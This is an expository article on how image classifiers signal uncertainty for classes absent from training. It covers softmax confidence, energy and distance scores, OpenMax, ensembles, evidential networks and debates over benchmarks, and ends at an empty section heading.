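# Testing whether image classifiers signal uncertainty on classes they were never trained on

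## What a classifier does when it meets a class it never learned

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Researchers train a network by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. The list stays the same after training, but the classifier will eventually receive a picture of something that is not on it. It will still return a label from the list, which Sun and Dong (2023) describe as inevitable in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. That classifier will name a dish.

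A wrong label does less harm if the classifier also signals uncertainty, because a person can then check the label. To test whether a classifier does this, researchers leave some classes out of its training and then show it pictures of them. The classes it learned to label are its known classes. A class is unknown if it is missing from both the labels and the labelled training pictures.

### One truck, five labels

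Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels. In *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), Louizos and Welling trained networks on five of the classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and held out the other five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the truck class includes only big trucks, the automobile class includes sedans and SUVs, and neither includes pickup trucks.

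The picture enters the network as a grid of colour values, and the last layer puts out five numbers, one for each known class. These raw numbers are the logits. Suppose that for this truck they are 5 for automobile, 2 for airplane, 0.5 for deer, 0 for cat and −1 for bird (the figures are invented). A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities, where K is the number of known classes:

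pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier's output for the truck is 93.4% automobile, 4.7% airplane, 1.0% deer, 0.6% cat and 0.2% bird. The predicted label is the class with the largest percentage, so the classifier labels the truck an automobile, and its output appears to signal little uncertainty.

The softmax denominator forces the five probabilities to sum to one, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The largest probability is always at least 20%, or 1/K with K classes, because five numbers below 1/5 would sum to less than one. It equals that minimum only when all the logits are equal, and it is seldom close to it, because exponentials turn modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities.

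Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. If all five logits for the truck were ten points lower, the result would still be 93.4% automobile. The probability therefore measures how far automobile beats the other four labels, not how well it describes the picture. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) calls softmax confidence a relative score for this reason. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same point in its notation. It writes the classifier's output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), where C is the set of known classes. This is the probability of label y given the picture x and given that the picture belongs to a known class. For a truck, that second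 condition is false. The user therefore also needs a score for whether the picture belongs to any known class.

### Rejecting below a threshold

The such score that takes the least computation is the top probability itself, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline for later methods to beat. The user picks a threshold, accepts the label if the top probability reaches it, and otherwise rejects the picture, perhaps by passing it to a person. The same rule works with any other score.

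The threshold rule can wrongly accept a picture of an unknown class or wrongly reject a picture of a known one. At a threshold of 90%, it accepts the truck above as an automobile. At 95%, it rejects the truck, but also every cat and bird whose top probability was 94%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A threshold of 20% or less rejects nothing, because the top probability is never below 20%.

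Both error rates can be high at the same threshold. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on photographs of birds from 100 known species and 100 unknown ones. At their threshold, it rejected 24% of the pictures of known species and accepted 16% of the pictures of unknown species. It accepted 44% of the pictures of unknown species to which the classifier gave a top probability of at least 90%.

The top probability can still help separate known images from unknown ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%, far too high to be read as the chance of being right. But pictures the classifier labelled correctly tended to score even higher, so the order of the scores was still informative. This order is usually summarised by AUROC, the probability that a random known image gets a higher confidence score than a random unknown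 one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs of scenes as the unknown images, although the average top probability on the scenes was 72%.

### Two reasons to be uncertain

The top probability ignores how the remainder is divided. Predictive entropy takes in all the probabilities and measures how evenly they are spread:

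H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. For five classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.61. The truck's entropy is 0.30, which is low.

A classifier might return 50% cat and 50% deer for a photograph too blurred to show which animal it is. It might also return 50% automobile and 50% airplane for a clear photograph of a truck, a class it never learned. The entropy is 0.69 in both cases, but the causes differ. Uncertainty about the blurred photograph is aleatoric, which means it comes from ambiguity in the input or its label. Uncertainty about the truck is epistemic, which means it comes from the classifier's lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with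 the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would answer only the question about the word.

Entropy combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) treats it as a measure of total uncertainty. The standard way to separate the two, set out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), requires many models that all fit the training data. The average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the entropy of their averaged prediction leaves the epistemic part, which is large when the models disagree. If one model is certain that a truck is an automobile and another is certain that it is an airplane, each has an entropy of zero, but their averaged prediction has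 an entropy of 0.69, all of it epistemic. This method doesn't work on a single set of softmax probabilities, because there is no disagreement between models to measure.

Researchers disagree about how firm this distinction is. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that even the uncertainty in the coin toss depends on what one measures, since a model given exact data about the throw could learn the physics that determines the result. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends dropping both terms because researchers have given them too many meanings.

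Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data can reduce. The objection to this definition that matters most for unknown classes is that it fails if "more data" means more of the same, which *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves. In the paper's example, all the training data come from one situation, where the labels are coin flips, but the classifier is asked about a second, where a hidden switch determines the label. No amount of training data gives any information about the switch, but a single example from the second situation reveals it. Similarly, another million pictures of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer would not teach a classifier what a truck is, but some labelled trucks would. The usual definition therefore works for unknown classes only if the extra data may come from outside the known ones.

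### New classes, new appearances

A truck differs from the training pictures in its class. A deer in a pencil sketch differs from them only in its looks. Researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift, and a change of appearance within the same classes covariate shift. Yang and colleagues state the difference in terms of the distribution of pictures, P(X), and of labels, P(Y). Covariate shift changes P(X) while the set of labels stays the same. Semantic shift changes P(Y), and P(X) with it, since trucks cannot join the test without pictures of trucks. (Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift with P(X) held fixed, which is hard to square with a class whose pictures were absent from training.)

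In most applications, a classifier should keep labelling images after a covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where one may want to reject anything that departs from the training data.

A handful of public datasets supply nearly all the known and unknown pictures in this field:

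- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale.
- notMNIST consists of letters in printed typefaces, and often provides the unknown images for an MNIST classifier.
- SVHN also shows the ten digits, in photographs of house numbers taken from the street.
- CIFAR-10 has the five known and five hidden classes listed above, each with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images.
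- CIFAR-100 has the same format with 100 other classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. Pickup truck, bus and streetcar are among them.
- TinyImageNet takes 200 classes from ImageNet.
- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs. The version in common use has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images, and researchers draw unknown classes from the thousands of others in the full database.

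Some unknown classes are much harder to tell apart from the known ones than others. Researchers call unknown images near out-of-distribution (near OOD) when they closely resemble the known classes and far OOD when they plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near because they too show particular objects. Their far group contains MNIST, SVHN, a set of textures and a set of scenes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same groups. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near images as having only semantic shift and far images as also having an obvious covariate shift.

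Similarity to the known classes doesn't separate near from far OOD data on ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything is close to one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the unknown datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" then means little more than "difficult", and the finding that detectors do worse on near OOD follows from the sorting. For classes held out of CIFAR-10, "near" still means similar to the known classes. A truck is very near when automobile is among the known classes, and would be less so if all the known classes were animals.

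### Three tasks that share a score

MSP can be used for several tasks, and one task may require accepting an image that another requires rejecting. Misclassification detection involves only known classes, and the score should be high when the predicted label is right and low when it is wrong. The goal of OOD detection is to identify images from outside the training distribution, which in practice mostly means images from unknown classes. Open-set recognition requires the system to reject unknown classes and label known ones correctly.

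| Picture and predicted label | Misclassification detection | OOD detection | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, labelled cat | accept | accept | accept |
| Cat, labelled deer | reject | accept | accept, but the label counts as an error |
| Truck, labelled automobile | not part of the test | reject | reject |

A low score for the mislabelled cat is a success in misclassification detection but a fault in OOD detection. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix network was better at telling CIFAR-100 pictures from MNIST digits but worse at telling its own right labels from its wrong ones. A user who wants only correct labels to get through needs both abilities, a combined goal that *TrustLoRA* (2025)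 calls failure detection. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger and colleagues counted four separate research fields working on it, each with its own measures and methods for comparison.

OOD detection and open-set recognition are more closely related. Yang and colleagues regard them as the same problem studied in different ways. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown and avoid extra training data, while OOD researchers usually take their unknown images from other datasets. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's.

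### Why researchers hold classes out

All these tests are indirect because, as *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) notes, the "ground truth" for uncertainty is usually not available. A dataset can record that a picture shows a cat, but not how uncertain a classifier ought to be about it, and no annotator could say whether a blurred cat deserves 60% or 70% confidence. One alternative is to check calibration, which means testing whether labels given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. This works for known classes, where one of the labels the classifier can give is right.

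When researchers don't know how uncertain a classifier should be about an image, they use classes held out of training, for which they at least know that every available label is wrong. A truck shown to a classifier with five other labels is an example. Louizos and Welling infer that when a digit classifier is shown letters, the ideal output gives every class the same probability, which maximizes entropy. That ideal isn't justified for the truck, which looks more like an automobile than a deer, so a person forced to choose among the five labels would not choose at random. A test based on AUROC has a weaker requirement that held-out images tend to get lower confidence scores than images from known classes.

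## The scores used to signal uncertainty

An image classifier first turns a picture x into a list of numbers called features, h(x), often several hundred or a few thousand long. Its last layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. Some confidence scores use the logits, some use the features, and others compare the outputs of several classifiers trained on the same classes. The unknown images a score fails to flag depend largely on which of these it uses.

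### Scores from the logits

MSP ignores the overall level of the logits, but two other common scores keep it. The maximum logit is simply the largest one, and the energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

maximum logit = max(z₁, …, z_K)

energy score = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

(Many papers put a minus sign in front of the energy, so that familiar pictures have low energy. With the sign used here, a higher score means that the picture is more likely to belong to a known class.) For a classifier with three classes, the scores compare as follows:

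| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 7 | 0.787 | 9 | 9.24 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 3 | 3.24 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.333 | 5 | 6.10 |

MSP is the same for the first two pictures, but the maximum logit and the energy score are much higher for the first. This difference is useful if pictures of unknown classes tend to produce smaller logits. That may often be the case, since a picture with few of the features the network learned from its known classes would have a low logit for every class.

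The third picture could be a photograph of an airplane, an automobile and a bird together. It gets the lowest MSP possible with three classes, although the classifier was trained on all three. The maximum logit and the energy score both rank it above the second picture.

The three scores are related by log(MSP) = maximum logit − energy score. The energy score is never below the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of classes, which is 1.61 for five classes and 6.91 for ImageNet's 1,000.

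The overall level of the logits is a by-product of training. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, so the logits (9, 7, 7) and (3, 1, 1) have the same loss, and the loss does not force the logits of an unknown class to be low. For example, a truck has wheels, windows and a metal body like an automobile, so it can produce a high automobile logit and pass as an automobile under all three scores.

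Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet to measure how often unknown images pass the score threshold. They set each threshold so that 95% of the known images passed. On average, over 60% of the unknown images passed with MSP, entropy, maximum logit and energy. These scores did about as well as chance on one unknown class, striped textures.

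### Distance to the training images

A network with 512 features and five classes compresses 512 numbers into five, so two pictures can have very different features and the same logits. A truck's features might be unusual in ways that the logits don't show. Distance-based scores measure how far the features of a new picture lie from those of the training pictures. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

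s(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features over the training pictures of class c, and the matrix Σ measures how much the features vary within classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where the training pictures vary a lot and enlarges them where the pictures vary little. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture 2 units from the class average along the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A picture 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, so it gets a much lower score.

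The nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from h(x) to the features of the k-th closest training picture, where the user chooses k. It requires no assumption about the shape of a class, which helps if, for example, automobiles form two separate clusters, but the user has to store the features of the training pictures.

Both scores fail when a network gives unknown images the same features as known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck), and it labelled 95% of the test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have. Scores computed from the logits cannot separate such images either, because images with identical features have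 identical logits.

Distance can also fail when the features do differ. The Mahalanobis distance adds up differences along hundreds of directions, and only a few of those directions may be useful. Li and colleagues used the unknown images to select the most useful directions for ImageNet classifiers, then recomputed the distance. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unknown images hurt with others, so a user can't make this selection without knowing which unknown classes will turn up.

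Li and colleagues estimated how much error would remain under any score by training a linear classifier to separate the features of known and unknown images. Even with the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on unknown classes close to those of ImageNet. They overstate this result when they call the remaining error irreducible, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can draw curved ones.

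### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that includes an "unknown" option. OpenMax measures distance between whole lists of logits. A picture of a hammerhead shark usually also raises the logits for great white sharks and other large fish, so a picture that raises only the hammerhead logit is suspicious, even if that logit is very high.

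Before the test, OpenMax requires two steps for each known class:

1. Average the logits of all the training pictures of that class that the network labelled correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these pictures lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used 20).

The Weibull distribution is a standard model for extreme values. It gives the probability that a picture at distance d from the average is an outlier for the class:

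F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

The fit determines the shift τ, the scale λ and the shape κ. At test time, OpenMax takes the α classes with the largest logits and gives the class ranked i a weight:

wᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × Fᵢ(dᵢ)

It multiplies each of these logits by its weight and adds up the amounts removed, zᵢ(1 − wᵢ), to get a logit for "unknown". Softmax then runs over K + 1 options. The system rejects the picture if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has the exponential term in place of F, which would reduce the logits of typical pictures and spare the outliers. The version here follows the paper's description.)

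Softmax labelled the truck an automobile with 93.4% probability, from logits of 5 for automobile, 2 for airplane and 0.5 or less for the other classes. If the truck lies far from the automobile average, OpenMax might give automobile a weight of 0.4 and leave the other weights at 1. The automobile logit then falls from 5 to 2, and "unknown" gets the other 3. The new probabilities are 53% for unknown and 19.5% each for automobile and airplane, so OpenMax rejects the truck.

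Bendale and Boult tested this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They used 50,000 pictures of known classes, 15,000 photographs from 360 unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling images", which are artificial patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than MSP did at its best threshold. It was especially good at rejecting the fooling images, so its advantage was probably smaller on real photographs of unknown classes than overall.

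OpenMax is weakest on unknown classes that resemble known ones. Bendale and Boult point out that an unknown kind of shark may produce much the same logits as a known shark. Its logits are then close to the known class's average, and only the threshold on the winning probability can reject it. The user must also choose several settings, including α and the number of distances in the Weibull fit. Bendale and Boult recommend choosing them with a sample of unknown images, which a user may not have.

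### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step. It normally stops after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same picture through the network M times, with different units switched off each time. Both methods multiply the computation needed to classify a picture by M, but the ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training by M.

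Either method produces M lists of class probabilities, p₁ to p_M. Their average, p̄, can supply an MSP or an entropy in the usual way. The disagreement between them is the mutual information, which is the epistemic part of the entropy:

mutual information = H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M))/M

Two ensembles of two networks, each with two classes, show what this adds:

| Predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
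|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. MSP and entropy are the same for both ensembles because they depend only on the average. Mutual information is positive only for the first ensemble, whose networks disagree.

Mutual information fails to signal uncertainty when the networks agree on a wrong label. Five networks trained on the same pictures may all learn that wheels and windows indicate an automobile. If all five then label a truck as an automobile with 95% probability, the score is close to zero. Adding more networks doesn't help if they learn the same association.

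The design of the networks can make such confident errors more likely. Most use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Far from the training data, ReLU makes the logits change linearly, so the gaps between them can keep growing as an input moves further away. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of how epistemic uncertainty divides among the classes, cites this kind of overconfidence and does not claim that mutual information detects unfamiliar inputs in general.

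### Evidence for each class

Evidential networks are a cheaper alternative, because they need only one network and one pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced softmax with a layer whose outputs can't be negative. They treat each output eₖ as an amount of evidence for class k and calculate:

S = (e₁ + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)

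u = K/S

pₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S

The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as the total grows. The values eₖ + 1 are also the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. More evidence makes this distribution narrower, and pₖ is its average. With five known classes:

| Evidence | S | u | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
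| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25 | 0.2 | 20% |

The last two rows have the same u because u depends only on the total evidence. An unknown image that gives some evidence for every class can therefore get a low u, even though no class has clearly more evidence than the others. MSP would signal uncertainty for this image. In the first row, however, only u shows that the network found no evidence.

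The network learns how much evidence to give from its training loss. For each picture, Sensoy and colleagues add the squared errors of the probabilities to the variances of the Dirichlet distribution. They also add a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes, which they phase in over the first ten passes through the training data. The loss is computed only on training pictures, so nothing directly teaches the network to give a truck zero evidence. Sensoy and colleagues mention that a network trained on handwritten digits may learn to treat a large circle as evidence for a zero. The letter O would presumably produce the same evidence.

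Researchers also dispute what u means. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence as pseudo-counts, as if the network had observed that many labels for the picture. They show that when S is large, the mutual information of the Dirichlet distribution is about (K − 1)/(2S), so it shrinks in proportion to u. But the network outputs the pseudo-counts, and they don't have to grow with the training set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that u therefore doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data, although epistemic uncertainty should. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) add that u can rise with more data.

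### Scores and datasets in current use

Recent papers still use most of these scores. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares its new method with seven others, including maximum logit, energy, nearest neighbour, two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, and ViM, which combines features and logits. Li and colleagues found that such combinations don't consistently beat MSP or the Mahalanobis distance alone.

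ImageNet is now a common source of known classes. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) uses it with four sets of unknown images. The two near sets are SSB-hard, which consists of ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000, and NINCO, a set of photographs that people checked to confirm that none showed those 1,000 classes. The two far sets are Textures and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of wild species. Researchers also still use CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, usually with other datasets as the unknown images, as *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) does.

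On the far sets, Hofman and colleagues found that deep ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network, and that evidential networks were among the worst methods. The single network was much more competitive at rejecting its own errors on known classes.

### Detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers run these tests to evaluate how well a method measures epistemic uncertainty, rather than to build a detector. Hofman and colleagues explain that an input from a distribution the classifier was not trained on is the clearest case of ignorance, so a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher for such inputs. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* likewise treats strong OOD detection as a sign that a method represents epistemic uncertainty well.

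A score can separate two sets of images without measuring uncertainty. For example, a program that checks whether a picture has any colour would separate CIFAR-10 photographs from the greyscale digits of MNIST almost perfectly. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty, unless one can rule out other explanations.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the largest comparison of this kind, testing nineteen methods on thirteen tasks. They trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though one method was too unstable for ImageNet. The tasks included OOD detection, predicting which labels are wrong, and predicting how much human annotators disagree about a picture. On ImageNet, they started every method from the same type of pretrained network, trained it for 50 passes through the data, and repeated the run with five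 random seeds. Where a method gave several predictions for a picture, they tried up to fourteen ways of reducing them to one number and reported the best.

The Mahalanobis distance came first at OOD detection on ImageNet, where the OOD images were ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions, all at the second of five levels of severity. It came first because it was the only method that had trained on corruptions of that level, and its advantage disappeared at the third level. DDU, which models the features in a similar way, came last with an AUROC of 67.5%. The Mahalanobis distance was also almost useless for predicting annotator disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a measure of epistemic uncertainty shouldn't respond to ambiguity in the picture.

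The result shows that a detector does well when its developers prepare it for the test. It is weaker evidence of how the detector handles unknown classes, because corrupting a picture is a covariate shift and leaves its class unchanged.

Mucsányi and colleagues also checked whether the standard formulas separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They calculated rank correlations between the two estimates, which are 1 when both put the pictures in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce both estimates. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. They also found that mutual information was often not the best score for OOD detection with an ensemble. With mutual information, a low-compute type of ensemble that had done well with another score did no better than an ordinary network.

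They also found that the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of the thirteen tasks. A method that ranks first on CIFAR-10 may therefore be mediocre on a larger dataset.

### Are the scores answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for finding unknown ones. Scores from the logits measure whether the classifier is uncertain about which known label to choose, and distance-based scores measure whether the features are unusual. Either can be wrong about whether the image comes from a different distribution, which is what the user wants to know.

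The errors occur in both directions, because uncertainty can be low for unknown images, such as the striped textures, and high for known images, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images from unknown classes, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of about 60%.

They argue that measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks as the classifier gets more pictures of known classes. With unlimited training data there would be none left, yet unknown classes would still exist. They showed this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from an existing network and estimating the uncertainty in the last layer only. As they added training pictures, this uncertainty shrank and OOD detection got worse, until it was close to that of a classifier with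 no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Critics of evidential networks make the opposite complaint, that the networks' uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data. Shrinking with more data, as a proper measure of epistemic uncertainty should, could thus make a score worse at detecting unknown classes.

Rejecting pictures that are improbable under a model of known pictures isn't ideal, even if the model is perfect. Li and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example in which known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known inputs scores each input by its closeness to 0, so it wrongly penalizes inputs around −2, which are rare but almost certainly known. Its AUROC is about 85.5%. Treating lower numbers as more likely to be known gives 92.1%, the best possible result, even though this score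 describes the known inputs very badly.

The best score in this example depends on where the unknown inputs lie. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the ideal score for OOD detection is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), where p_ood is the distribution of the unknown inputs and p_id that of the known ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more unknown inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio doesn't depend on the labels of the known classes or on the classifier's predictions, so it isn't a measure of the classifier's uncertainty.

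The best reply to Li and colleagues' claim about unlimited data is that their experiment fixed the features and left only the last layer uncertain, so enough pictures could determine every uncertain weight. A whole network is more flexible, so even if unlimited pictures of five known classes determined its predictions for those classes, two networks could match on all of them and still disagree about trucks. Similarly, in Young's example of the hidden switch, more data from the first situation never reveals what happens in the second. Epistemic uncertainty about a truck therefore need not vanish as data grows. This defends the idea of epistemic uncertainty more than the existing scores, because an ensemble detects the uncertainty only if its networks happen to disagree.

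An imperfect score can still be useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty, with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, and found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably. Li and colleagues say that MSP remains highly competitive and that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

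Errors in the test also cause some failures. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that included a training class among its supposedly unknown images. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. But the paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, whose argument applies even to benchmarks without such flaws.

Researchers still use OOD detection to evaluate uncertainty measures despite the criticism. For example, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) cites Li and colleagues but uses OOD detection, along with other tests, to evaluate its own measure of epistemic uncertainty.

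### Measuring epistemic uncertainty more directly

Paplhám and colleagues propose a different test, in which a good epistemic score should be high on pictures where the classifier has high "regret". They define regret as the classifier's expected error on a picture minus the expected error of the best possible prediction. If annotators split 60% to 40% between cat and dog, even the best prediction will often be wrong, and regret excludes that unavoidable error.

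Calculating regret requires the true probabilities of the labels. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test picture, and treated the share of votes for each class as its true probability. They then ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores identified regret, and again by how well those scores detected OOD pictures. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD, so a method's rank at detection barely predicted its rank at identifying regret. Repeating the regret test with another random seed gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, so chance alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

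The size of the mismatch depends on the data and the measure of error. With other measures of error on CIFAR-10H, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. On a set of face photographs labelled by apparent age, they were 0.64 for near OOD and 0.47 for far OOD.

Paplhám and colleagues also question whether high correlations prove that a method fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts themselves had a correlation of 0.87, because the classifiers made most of their errors on ambiguous pictures. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection, but they estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet was at most 0.45. The high correlations are therefore better evidence of failure on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

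Regret can't replace tests with unknown classes, however. When a classifier with no truck label classifies a picture of a truck, every label it can choose is wrong, so its prediction and the best possible one both have an error rate of 100%. If regret is measured by counting wrong labels, it is zero, and the classifier appears to have no epistemic uncertainty about the truck.

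## Training on half of CIFAR-10 and testing on the other half

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2016, along with a test on unknown classes that later papers copied and changed. They trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and calculated the predictive entropy for each image in two test sets, MNIST digits and notMNIST letters. They expected predictions to be closer to uniform for the letters.

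They drew histograms of the entropy for ensembles of different sizes and for Monte Carlo dropout with different numbers of passes. Both methods had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly as they added networks, while dropout still gave many letters an entropy close to zero.

Part of this rise comes from averaging, because the entropy of an averaged prediction is never below the average entropy of the individual predictions. Adding networks therefore tends to raise entropy for familiar images too. This makes the histograms for digits essential, since they show that the ensemble remained confident about the classes it had learned.

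Lakshminarayanan and colleagues repeated the test with a classifier trained on SVHN house numbers, using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknown images, and again found dropout overconfident. In a third test, they trained only on ImageNet's dogs and treated its other classes as unknown. The uncertainty estimates for those other classes improved as the ensemble grew.

They also measured how often a user would get the right label on a mixture of digits and letters if the user accepted only predictions whose top probability reached a threshold. Every accepted letter counted as an error. Suppose 9,000 digits and 1,000 letters pass a threshold of 90%, and 99% of those digits are labeled correctly. Accuracy among the accepted images is then 8,910 out of 10,000, or 89%, and almost all the errors are letters. In the experiment, dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, and ensembles did much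 better.

Accuracy above a threshold has a direct practical meaning, but it depends on how common unknown images are. If the mixture in the example had a tenth as many letters, about 100 would pass the threshold, and the same classifier would have 98% accuracy above it.

### Five classes in, five classes out

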